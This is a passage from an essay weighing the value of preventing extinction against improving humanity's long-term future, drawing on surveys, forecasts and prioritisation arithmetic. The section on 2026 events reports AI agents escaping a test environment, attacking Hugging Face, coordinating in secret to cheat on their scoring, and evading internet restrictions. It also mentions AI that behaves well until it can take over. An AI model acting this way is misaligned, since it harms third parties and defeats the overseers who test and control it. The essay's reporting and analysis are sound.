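Riché concludes that preventing extinction from nuclear war or engineered diseases would lose three quarters of its long-term value, while alignment work would keep all of it. Stopping a misaligned AI from spreading would become worthwhile even after it had destroyed humanity, because doing so would leave resources for others. He also suggests that controlling weak, early AIs could do harm, since those AIs might kill everyone without being able to settle space, but he thinks the value of this work is unlikely to turn negative.

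His comparison uses the average human civilisation, but an effort against extinction may save worse ones. Suppose other civilisations are about as good as the average surviving world in the two-state example, which is worth 12.0%, and would recover 75% of that value. Extinction would then leave a future worth 9.0%, so saving a world worth 1.9% from extinction would lose 7.1%. Preventing a takeover by a worthless AI that kept other civilisations out would still gain 1.9%. Preventing the extinction of such a world does harm whenever other civilisations would recover more than about 16% of the average surviving world's value.

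Riché's inputs are very speculative. He had spent about a hundred hours studying each of the two estimates. His 80% range for how well others would use resources, compared with humanity, runs from a quarter as well to twice as well. Combined with his 84%, this means others might recover from 21% to 168% of the value. The case for similarity also rests largely on ignorance. He argues that we can hardly predict what our own descendants will do, so we have little reason to expect them to do better or worse than anyone else's. One objection is that people alive now can influence humanity's future but not that of aliens. Riché replies that his claim is about how good each future is expected to be, regardless of who can influence it.

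The 84% comes from existing models of how common spacefaring civilisations are, and a more conservative model gives 64%. Both figures assume evidential decision theory, applied to a person's exact copies elsewhere in the universe. A person has more copies in a universe with many civilisations, so such universes count for more. They are also the universes where other civilisations would take over humanity's resources. For a causal decision theorist, the share falls to at most 50% on the model behind his best guess and at most 1% on the conservative one. If other civilisations used resources 90% as well as humanity, preventing extinction in the two-state example would lose 3.5% at the 50% limit and gain 1.8% at the 1% limit.

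## What forecasts and recent events show

The evidence on whether dangerous worlds are badly run is indirect, and comes from forecasts and the events of 2026. Many forecasts estimate the chance of survival, and a few estimate how good the future will be afterwards. In 2026, AI developers lost control of some of their own systems and had to decide how to respond.

### Estimates of survival

AI Impacts, a research organisation, regularly surveys people who publish AI research. In December 2024 it invited 19,874 researchers to its fourth survey, and about a tenth replied. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports them. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences the survey draws on.

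The survey's most quoted question asks for the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

Two smaller polls came out in autumn 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill quotes lower figures from the forecasting site Metaculus and from superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events.

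| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | An AI catastrophe this century | More than four in ten said at least 10% |
| 50 Nordic researchers and experts, 2026 | Extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control from AI before 2050 | From low to as high as 80% |
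| Metaculus, as quoted in August 2025 | Human extinction | About 4% |
| Superforecasters, as quoted in August 2025 | Human extinction | 1% |
| Toby Ord | Any existential catastrophe this century | 16% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in definition. An AI takeover that left people alive but powerless would count in the top two rows but not in the Metaculus row. People often ignore this distinction when they repeat the figures. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI says the median researcher gives about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", although the question researchers answered also covers disempowerment that kills nobody.

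Definitions mattered even more in a written debate that Tremlett hosted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). The debate defined extinction as the end of all intelligent life that came from Earth, so an AI that killed everyone and carried on by itself would not count as extinction. Fin Moorhouse put the risk of extinction this century at much less than 1%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, did not think such an AI would count as life that matters, and put the risk at about 90% if there is no moratorium. Their estimates differ partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they were estimating different events.

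Forecasters also have little practice with questions like these. A professional forecaster commenting on MacAskill's post quoted Nuño Sempere's argument that short-term forecasting can teach the wrong habits. If a disaster has a 2% chance each year, people who always predict that it won't happen will usually have the better record for decades. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' 1% estimate, but it does not make the researchers' 10% estimate more reliable.

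Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%, the same as the researchers'. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written. Their answers therefore don't add support for the researchers' estimate.

### Estimates of what follows survival

Very few people have estimated the value of the future given survival. MacAskill uses an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one, but only as an illustration. The alignment researcher Eric Neyman estimates a 75% chance of no AI takeover and, if there is none, a 20% chance that the future goes extremely well. He thinks most of the possible value lies in those extremely good futures. If they were worth 100% and all others nothing, his F would be 20%, twice MacAskill's figure.

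A question in the AI Impacts surveys might supply many more estimates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the wording from the 2016 round. Respondents assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good (e.g., rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

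*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median probabilities from 2016 of 20% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one. If we treat "extremely bad" as failure to survive, dividing 20 by the remaining 95 gives a 21% chance of an extremely good outcome given survival, which is very close to Neyman's figure.

But this agreement means little. The two medians may come from different people, so the division should use each person's own answers. It is also unclear which outcomes respondents counted as extremely bad. In the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a mean of 9% for extremely bad outcomes and 16.2% for extinction or severe disempowerment. The 9% comes from the five-outcome question, which assumes that very advanced AI exists and so should give the higher figure. Some researchers may regard permanent disempowerment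 as only moderately bad, or the wording of a question may change their answers a great deal.

The top category causes a bigger problem, because "rapid growth in human flourishing" could describe a future worth 90% of the best feasible one or a future worth 1% of it. If extremely good futures are worth 5% of the best feasible one on average and all other futures are worth nothing, a 21% chance of an extremely good future gives an F of about 1%. The survey therefore shows roughly how hopeful researchers are about the future if humanity survives, but we cannot calculate F from it.

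### What these figures leave out

Even perfect estimates of S and F would describe only the average surviving world. Two people could agree that the chance of survival is 80% and that the future is then worth 12%, but disagree about the value of saved worlds. One might have MacAskill and Trammell's well-run and badly run states in mind, which would make the average saved world worth 1.9%. The other might think that every possible world has a 20% risk and a future worth 12%, which would make saved worlds worth 12% too.

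The AI Impacts data suggest at most a weak link between forecasters' pessimism about survival and their pessimism about what follows. In 2023, many researchers who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes also gave high probabilities to good ones. Of those who were pessimistic overall, 58.6% put at least 5% on an extremely good outcome. Optimism about survival can also accompany pessimism about what follows. In *Discussion Thread*, which collected comments from the same debate week as Tremlett's symposium, one commenter thought alignment would be easy but feared that governments or companies would use obedient AI to lock humanity into a dystopia.

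A strong correlation between forecasters' estimates of risk and of the future's value would not settle whether saved worlds are worse than surviving ones either, since a gloomy temperament could make a person more pessimistic about both. An optimist might put the risk at 5% and the value of the future at 20%, while a pessimist puts them at 50% and 5%. Each may still believe that danger and value are unrelated, and therefore that saved worlds are as good as surviving ones.

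Deferring to forecasters who disagree can lead a person to value saved worlds less than surviving worlds on average, even if no forecaster accepts that discount. For someone who thinks the optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right, the more dangerous of the two possible worlds also has the poorer future. If effort removes the same share of the risk in both, the average saved world is worth 6.4% and the average surviving world 14.8%. This discount is reasonable if the two forecasters disagree because they have noticed different facts about the world, but not if one of them is just more optimistic by temperament.

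Experts have also estimated some of the dangers that might share a cause. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that they gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 18% from the concentration of power and 16.6% from an AI race. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so humanity would still have a long future after most of them.

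The experts evidently worry about harm from both dangerous AI capabilities and concentrated power, but they did not say how often the two would occur together. Both would occur about 4% of the time if they were independent, and 18% of the time if every world with harm from concentrated power also had harm from dangerous capabilities. The common-cause argument depends on a figure closer to 18%, but the published estimates are consistent with either.

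### Questions that would measure the difference

Better questions could measure the selection effect. The three suggested below do not come from any existing survey. Those about value use the same scale as F.

1. *The historians' verdict.* Suppose that there has been no AI takeover by 2100, and that historians agree there would have been one without a particular safety measure. How valuable do you expect the future to be? How valuable do you expect it to be if you know only that there was no takeover?
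2. *The agreement.* By the end of 2028, the United States and China either will or will not have an enforceable agreement on testing advanced AI. How likely is each case? In each, what is the risk of takeover, how far would another thousand safety researchers lower it, and how valuable is the future if there is no takeover?
3. *The broken promises.* Of the AI developers that report a serious loss of control in 2027, what share will have weakened a public promise about something other than safety by the end of 2028? What share of the other developers will have done so?

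The question about historians is the most direct because its two answers estimate the value of the average saved world and the average surviving world. It is also the hardest to answer because people have to imagine a world narrowly avoiding catastrophe without being told what kind of world it is.

The agreement question splits the problem into two cases. Suppose a forecaster thinks an agreement is 20% likely. With an agreement, the risk of takeover is 5%, the extra researchers lower it by half a percentage point, and the future is worth 15%. Without one, the risk is 20%, the researchers lower it by a full percentage point, and the future is worth 8%. The average saved world is then worth 8.8% and the average surviving world 9.6%, so the ordinary calculation is too high by a factor of only 1.1. This captures only the part of the selection effect connected with the agreement. A forecaster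 who also thought that computing efficiency mattered would have to give estimates for more cases.

People have answered parts of this question. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Nobody seems to have asked him what the risk would be with a slowdown, or how good the future would be in either case. The 272 experts came closer to a full comparison by judging each risk both under business as usual and with cost-effective precautions. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power were among five risks that stayed above 10% even with precautions.

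Only the question about promises would have an answer soon. But there are few leading developers, and honest companies report more incidents than secretive ones, which could make the most trustworthy developers look the most dangerous. A panel would have to judge the outcomes of the other two questions, so forecasts would predict the panel's opinion, not the event itself. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes how the institute confused the two when reporting a result from its panel of AI experts. It presented the result as the probability of rapid AI progress, but the experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. The institute corrected its report after critics noticed the error.

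### What happened in 2026

In July, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know this was happening, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, which adds that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

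Both OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed some of their work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower development and for placing outside evaluators in AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Later that month, after another agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

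Recent events offer some hope that the world will correct its own course on AI. In Tremlett's symposium in March 2025, MacAskill predicted that people's strong but dormant wish to survive would gradually turn into action as the signs of danger grew. Much of what followed fits his prediction. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that by late July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies had called for an international framework that could slow development. Researchers' views may have shifted too. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 34% wanted faster progress and 34% wanted slower progress. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, nearly 40% wanted slower progress and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, but this is weak evidence of a change because the poll was small and surveyed different people.

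The same year's events can also suggest that competition prevailed. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that people there understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. OpenAI began releasing a new model, Astra, within weeks of its first pause, and its agents escaped their restrictions again before the month ended. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher, thought Amodei's proposal did too little because, in his view, companies exaggerate how much they depend on each other and could simply stop.

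Governments have done less than the companies' critics wanted. TVW reports that, as of November, the United States relied on developers voluntarily letting intelligence agencies screen new models before release, and President Trump was stressing the need to beat China. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the race could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties. There may also be little time. The title of a November update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives 2027 as the expected year of an intelligence explosion, as cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

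The order of events favours a reading somewhere between these two. Anthropic weakened its pledge before the summer's incidents, and the pauses came after them. Companies may yield to competitive pressure while the danger is hypothetical and become careful once they have seen it. This pattern would protect people from AI systems that cause obvious trouble early on, but much less from a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over.

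### What the events say about saved worlds

The events of one year are better evidence about which kind of world this is than about how danger and value are related across possible worlds, which events in a single world cannot show. In the two-state example, suppose that after a breach like the one in July, developers would pause 80% of the time in a well-run world and 50% of the time in a badly run one, where they might still want to avoid lawsuits. Seeing them pause then raises the probability that this world is well run from 50% to 62%.

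That lowers the total risk from 20% to about 16% and raises the value of the average surviving world from 12.0% to 13.9% of the best feasible future. But if effort removes the same share of the risk in both states, the value of the average saved world rises only from 1.9% to 2.4%, and the ordinary calculation is still too high by a factor of 5.8. In that case, becoming much more hopeful about 2026 gives a person almost no reason to change the discount.

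Self-correction could even increase the discount for new efforts, by MacAskill's argument about work that nobody else has done. Extra safety work would be decisive mainly in worlds where companies ignore warnings or never receive any. Worlds where companies ignore warnings are probably badly run. Those where no warnings come may be well run but unlucky, and saving them would be worth much more.

People working on safety did contribute to the correction in 2026, however. METR and Redwood could investigate the July breach because people had spent years building organisations with the necessary skills. The pauses are therefore partly a result of past safety work, and they are weak evidence about whether one more researcher is needed now.

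The two readings lead to different predictions for 2027. If the world is correcting itself, we would expect developers to maintain their pauses until outsiders have checked the new safeguards, even when a rival releases a stronger model. We would also expect voluntary screening to become compulsory, or at least to delay some releases. If competition is outweighing caution, we would expect pauses to get shorter as rivals catch up, companies to rewrite their commitments shortly before they become burdensome, and breaches to recur for familiar reasons. A single long pause by a company that was losing its lead would be stronger evidence of correction than any number of statements in favour of caution.

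None of those outcomes would show whether a world that is careful about AI risk also has a good future. Testing that would require watching how the same governments and companies handle matters that do not threaten their own survival, such as the legal rights of AI systems or the ownership of resources in space. If those that take the most care over AI takeover also make the most progress on these matters, danger and poor futures probably share a cause. If they agree on safety but neglect these other matters, a world's record on risk is of little use in predicting what it will do with its future.

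## What follows for choosing what to work on

People who want the long-run future to go well can try to make survival more likely or to make the future better if humanity survives. A discount on saved worlds lowers the value of survival work and leaves the value of improving the future almost unchanged. Whether the discount should change anyone's plans depends on how the two kinds of work compared before it was applied.

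### The size of each problem

In Forethought's 2025 report, MacAskill and Trammell suppose that S, the chance of surviving this century, is 80%, and that F, the value of the future given survival, is 10% of the value of the best feasible future. The risk of existential catastrophe is then 20%, and a surviving future loses 90% of the value it could have had. They ask how much value someone would gain by solving 1% of each problem.

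gain from cutting the risk by 1% = 0.01 × 20% × 10% = 0.02%

gain from cutting lost flourishing by 1% = 0.01 × 90% × 80% = 0.72%

Cutting lost flourishing is therefore worth 36 times as much. But raising F by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising S by one percentage point. MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal shares of each problem, as Cotton-Barratt does.

The ratio is S/(1 − S) times (1 − F)/F, here 4 × 9 = 36, so it is sensitive to both estimates. The last three rows of this table show calculations for people who are more pessimistic about survival.

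| S | F | Value of a 1% cut in lost flourishing, relative to a 1% cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 50% | 10% | 9 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.09 |

MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher ratios and settle on about 100. Seth Herd, who works full-time on alignment, objected in the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that the chance of survival is nowhere near its maximum. He thinks nobody who has looked at the arguments in detail can defend putting the risk of disaster below 10%, and that people become more pessimistic the longer they study alignment. Another commenter, Arepo, suspected selection bias, because people who reject the arguments have little reason to publicise their views. But the comparison favours flourishing even at a 50% risk, where a 1% cut in lost flourishing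 is worth nine times as much as a 1% cut in risk.

These figures are all based on a saved world being worth F. In MacAskill and Trammell's two-state example, saved worlds are worth only 1.9%, because most of them are badly run. A 1% cut in risk then gains 0.0038% instead of 0.02%, and the ratio rises from 36 to about 190. MacAskill and Trammell do not calculate this ratio. If F is replaced by the example's true average for surviving worlds, 12.0%, the ratio rises similarly, from 29 to 185.

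Work on flourishing could also face a selection effect. If a person's effort is decisive only where nobody else has acted, someone who improves the future is probably in a badly run world, which is less likely to survive. MacAskill and Trammell see no strong argument for discounting the work for this reason, and in their example the discount would be small. The chance of survival is 62% in the badly run state and 80% overall, so work that helped only badly run worlds would lose less than a quarter of its value.

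The discount on survival work reverses a choice only if the discount is larger than survival work's original lead. Suppose someone thinks a safety project does three times as much good as a project on the legal rights of AI systems. A sixfold discount would put the safety project behind. If they thought the safety project did twenty times as much good, they would still choose it.

### How much one person can change

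Solving 1% of one problem may take far more resources than solving 1% of the other. MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, which makes each extra person more useful, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. They think the two roughly cancel. In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), who works for Forethought, estimates that around ten people are specifically trying to secure a near-best long-term future. He allows that many others improve the future without aiming to.

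If neglectedness and tractability cancelled out, flourishing would keep its full 36-fold lead over survival. MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that it is "at least in the same ballpark" as survival, which seems wise given how rough the guesses are. Flourishing might be ten times more neglected and 100 times less tractable, or the reverse, so its lead could be anywhere from 3.6-fold to 360-fold. With the discount on saved worlds, the range is about 19 to 1,900. Anyone who accepts their other numbers should favour flourishing even without the discount, so the discount matters more to people who think flourishing is much harder to influence than MacAskill and Trammell do.

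People who learn that AI might kill them may act without further persuasion, but few will make sacrifices so that distant star systems are put to good use. Some may resist, for example if giving AI systems welfare rights would cost them money. Many decisions about the long-run future will come later in an intelligence explosion than the danger of takeover. By then, people may have far more help from AI, and work done today may be irrelevant. MacAskill and Trammell think this often greatly reduces the value of early work, though they add that a 90% reduction can still leave a lot. Because new fields take years to develop, they think the work looks best if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at least three years away.

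On the other side, they argue that tractability generally varies less between problems than importance and neglectedness do. Suppose that doubling the resources spent on an ordinary problem solves 10% of it. If a problem is ten times less tractable, the same progress takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. If it is ten times more tractable, one doubling solves all of it. By this reasoning, flourishing could be 100 times less tractable than survival only if survival were near the easy extreme and flourishing near the hard one. The top of their range therefore looks too pessimistic, unless flourishing is one of the rare problems that nobody has any idea how to approach.

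MacAskill and Trammell are moved most by the history of AI safety. A decade ago they doubted that anyone could do much about AI takeover, and the field had very few places to work or donate. Researchers then found smaller versions of the problem in existing systems and founded organisations to study them. MacAskill and Trammell expect work on flourishing to develop in the same way. For instance, nobody is seriously dividing up other star systems yet, but governments will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and those rules could set a precedent. This history is encouraging but selective, since AI safety is one of the speculative fields that did grow, and a fair test would also count the fields that people tried to start and abandoned.

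Uncertainty about the difficulty of flourishing gives a reason to favour survival. In Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato point out that a 10% chance of a great future could mean that the outcome is open, or that it is already nearly settled and we don't know which way. They assume, as in the log-odds example earlier, that effort does most good when the chance of success is near 50%. The expected effect of a small effort is then proportional to

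m(1 − m) − variance

where m is the average estimate of the chance and the variance measures how widely the possible true chances are spread. If the chance is known to be 10%, this is 0.09. If there is a 90% probability that a great future is impossible and a 10% probability that it is guaranteed, the variance is also 0.09, and effort achieves nothing.

With Moorhouse's best guesses, this uncertainty lowers the expected effect of flourishing work by about 60%. Survival work loses less because people know more about what threatens survival, so it looks about twice as promising relative to flourishing work as it did before, a change he calls modest. That would reduce the ratio from 190 to about 95. He also expects survival and flourishing to go together, since a civilisation competent enough to survive is probably more likely to do well afterwards. The same link makes saved worlds worse than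 average.

### Whether survival will stay neglected

MacAskill expects survival to attract much more attention as the danger becomes obvious, because people badly want to live. This expectation is also open to Rohin Shah's objection that large failures of rationality are normal whenever a problem requires foresight. If people routinely fail to protect themselves from distant dangers, survival work could remain neglected until it is too late.

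MacAskill thought Shah's comparison with ageing research confused beliefs with preferences. People who pay for sports teams instead of research may care more about sport. Another commenter, JackM, added that death in old age seems less bad than death in youth, and that anyone can benefit from the research without paying for it. Shah answered that a group can behave irrationally even if most of its members do not. JackM agreed that the risk could be high because people find extinction hard to imagine, since it has never happened to humanity. But he still thought great futures were more neglected, partly because ideas such as creating huge numbers of happy digital minds sound strange.

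Shah's objection weakens the selection effect and suggests that survival will stay more neglected than MacAskill expects. The pauses at AI companies in 2026 suggest that people respond to visible danger, but they are weaker evidence that people will respond to dangers that give no warning, where Shah's objection is strongest.

### When survival is unlikely

The table shows that survival work is worth more than flourishing work once S falls below F. At a 1% chance of survival and an F of 10%, a 1% cut in risk is worth 11 times as much as a 1% cut in lost flourishing. Flourishing work could still be worth more in principle if F were much lower. Guaranteeing survival would multiply the value of the future by 100, and a project could multiply F by more than that only if F started below 1%. But F describes only the worlds that survive, which may be very different from ours if survival is unlikely.

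If AI will almost certainly cause extinction on the present course, humanity survives mostly in worlds where something unexpected happens. For example, a small group might use AI to seize power, terrorists might destroy the data centres, or civilisation might collapse and lose most of its knowledge. Present trends and institutions are a poor guide to these worlds, so it is hard to estimate what a project would achieve in them.

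The scenarios in which humanity survives also differ greatly from one another. A policy that moves power from AI companies to governments might improve the future if humanity survived because governments acted on an early warning, but make it worse if humanity survived because reckless governments started a nuclear war that halted AI research. The event that saved humanity may also erase a project's effects. For example, a carefully negotiated law on AI rights would probably not survive a coup.

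Considering only worlds where humanity survives could even change a person's moral beliefs. Suppose there is a 30% chance that humans are special in some deep way. The chance that animals have as much moral weight as people is 10% if humans are special and 80% if they are not, which gives 59% overall. Suppose also that people can build machines as intelligent as themselves with a 50% chance if humans are special and a 90% chance if they are not. Finally, suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving if such machines are possible and a 70% chance if they are not. In surviving worlds, the chance that humans are special rises to 66%, and the chance that animals have equal moral weight falls to 34%. Someone planning for those worlds would have less reason to work on animal welfare. These inputs are invented, and the result depends on a link between what makes humans hard to imitate and what makes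 them matter morally.

The reason for pessimism about survival also matters. If survival depended only on the random starting settings of one AI system, the worlds that survived would be ordinary apart from one piece of luck, and work on flourishing would be no harder in them than usual.

Survival work avoids some of these difficulties. In a world that this work saves, the work explains why humanity survived, so there need not have been a coup or a collapse. The saved world may therefore be more familiar than worlds that survive without help. If survival is unlikely everywhere, saved worlds are also nearly a fair sample of surviving ones, as in the log-odds example, and the discount almost disappears. Very pessimistic people therefore have several reasons to concentrate on survival, and the selection effect does little to weaken them.

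### People alive today

Nearly all the value considered so far is in the distant future. MacAskill sets aside more obvious reasons to prevent a catastrophe, such as not wanting to die or to lose everyone you love, though he does not deny that they matter. For people moved mainly by those reasons, the discount matters much less, because preventing extinction saves about eight billion people whether the world is run well or badly.

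Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated how much good reducing extinction risk does on a *person-affecting view*, which gives little or no weight to creating happy people who would not otherwise exist. The world then had 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so he counted 32.5 lost years per person, or 247 billion in all. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century and a project that costs $1 billion a year and removes a hundredth of that risk. Allowing for uncertainty, his model gave a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life saved, with a mean of $9,200.

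That is worse value than the best global health charities but better than much health spending in rich countries. A commenter on Lewis's post used more pessimistic assumptions about AI. If AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and $1 billion of research would remove a hundredth of that risk, saving a life would cost $125. The commenter estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets, spends $3,000 to $7,000 or more to save a life. Both estimates of the value of AI research depend on how far a billion dollars would lower the risk, which nobody has measured.

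Some discount still applies to people alive today, because their lives may be worse in a badly run world. If their remaining years in the two-state example were worth half as much there, the ordinary calculation would be too high by a factor of 1.5, compared with 6.3 for the long-run future. The difference between the two worlds would be larger if aligned AI could give people extremely long and happy lives, a possibility Lewis mentions, because a badly run world might reserve such lives for a few.

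Many people care about both the present and the distant future. If someone ordinarily calculates that half the value of preventing a takeover comes from saving people alive today, a 6.3-fold discount on the other half leaves 58% of the total. The discount would change their decision only if they already favoured flourishing, or nearly did.

Some versions of the person-affecting view lead to a very different conclusion. A commenter on Lewis's post observed that many defenders of the view count future bad lives against an outcome but give no weight to future good ones. On that view, the future lives in a saved world can only make the outcome worse, so the chance that the world goes badly matters even more than it does to someone who wants to maximize happiness.

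### AI compared with other dangers

People choosing among survival projects also need to know whether the discount differs between risks. Trammell's comparison of asteroids with nuclear war suggests asking what we could infer about the world from a rescue. The two-state values roughly show how much the answer could matter. The table assumes that the risk is small, that well-run and badly run worlds are equally common and worth 19% and 1% respectively, and that effort removes the same share of the risk in both.

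| How many times as dangerous badly run worlds are | Average saved world |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 19 | 1.9% |

Asteroids belong in the top row, since a society's behavior doesn't affect whether one is heading for Earth. A well-run world might be better at deflecting one, but this would probably change the figure only slightly. Natural pandemics are roughly similar, although governments that catch outbreaks early and share information would suffer fewer of the worst ones.

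What we would learn about the world from preventing an engineered pandemic depends on who would have released the disease. If a state would have released it in a war, we would learn much the same as from preventing a deliberate nuclear war. If one person would have released it, we would learn little about everyone else. A commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* cited Steven Pinker's argument that individual terrorism is easy yet very rare, which suggests that few people want to cause as much harm as possible. Another reader replied that technology is lowering the skill needed for mass murder, so the past is a poor guide. If so, a world that only just stopped a lone attacker may be well run but still in danger, because the next attacker will have the same tools. Its future would be less valuable mainly because it might be short.

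One of Trammell's readers recalled that the risk researcher Seth Baum had explored a related idea about nuclear war. If a violent civilisation could recover from a war fairly quickly, it might be better for it to collapse before it invented weapons that could end the species. Preventing the war would then preserve that civilisation until it had those weapons. Relying on this would be very dangerous, because nobody knows whether the survivors would recover or be any more peaceful.

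The risk of AI takeover has a mixture of causes. Needing to be rescued from it would be a bad sign about society if the cause was a reckless race, but little evidence about society if the cause was a hard technical problem. It might also show that computers can produce more value than expected, a good sign that is absent for the other dangers. It seems reasonable to place AI somewhere between asteroids and deliberate nuclear war, but exactly where depends on how much of the risk comes from the race.

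These differences can change the order of two risks only if they were already close. Saved worlds are worth at least 1% in the table, so the discount is at most tenfold. By Ord's estimates, the total existential risk over the next century is about 1,700 times the natural risk. Even after a tenfold discount, removing a hundredth of the total risk would do about 170 times as much good as removing a hundredth of the natural risk. AI and engineered pandemics are more likely to be close enough for the discount to matter. But if badly run futures were worse than nothing, the tenfold limit would no longer apply, and preventing some dangers could do harm.

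### Whether such estimates can guide anyone

Gloor and another of Trammell's readers took the idea seriously but doubted that studying it would help much with decisions. Their doubts seem reasonable when a comparison depends on knowing whether badly run worlds are twice or nineteen times as dangerous.

A more practical doubt is that few interventions predictably affect the risk of extinction without also affecting the quality of the future, or the reverse. According to *Propose a debate topic*, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week in March 2025 on whether extra effort does more good by making extinction less likely or by improving the futures in which humanity survives. In *jackva's quick takes*, the forum user jackva saw no clear benefit in publicly debating such questions, for this reason. Publicly weighing extinction against other losses could also alienate potential allies.

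In the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, Ben West doubted that people can find projects that reliably improve the future. For example, giving digital beings rights might protect them from abuse, but they could soon outnumber and effectively disempower humans. JackM replied that a world full of happy digital beings would be a flourishing one even if humans had lost control. People who disagree about that will disagree about whether giving digital beings rights did good or harm, whereas nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction. West therefore thought preventing extinction was often one of the most reliable ways to improve the future.

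DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that we are unaware of many of the possibilities that determine how much good an action does, and that we understand even the familiar ones only vaguely. He concludes that there are many reasonable ways to assign probabilities and values, and no good reason to pick one or to average them. On his rule, one action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every reasonable assignment. If each action has the higher expected value under some assignments, we cannot rank them.

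DiGiovanni's example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He supposes that the research makes a lasting takeover by misaligned AI two percentage points less likely and a future under benevolent humans one point more likely. Nearly all of the remaining point goes to other outcomes, which he values at zero in this case. If the takeover is worth 0.7 and the benevolent human future 2, the research has a net value of 0.0058 on his scale. If the human future is worth only 0.2, perhaps because people turn out to be unusually stubborn about moral questions, the net value is -0.0122. He thinks both values for the human future are consistent with our evidence. The research might also make takeover more likely, for instance by making AI companies complacent.

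DiGiovanni says he made up the numbers, since his point is that nobody can justify narrower ranges. This is a serious problem for the ratio of 190, which assumes that a takeover is worth nothing and that each state has one exact value. If he is right, the size of the discount is indeterminate, because nobody knows enough to compare the value of a saved world with the value of what would have replaced it.

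Philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, do not think any plausible degree of imprecision would undermine the case for longtermism. They cannot see how a reasonable person could think that efforts against AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how easily such efforts could backfire.

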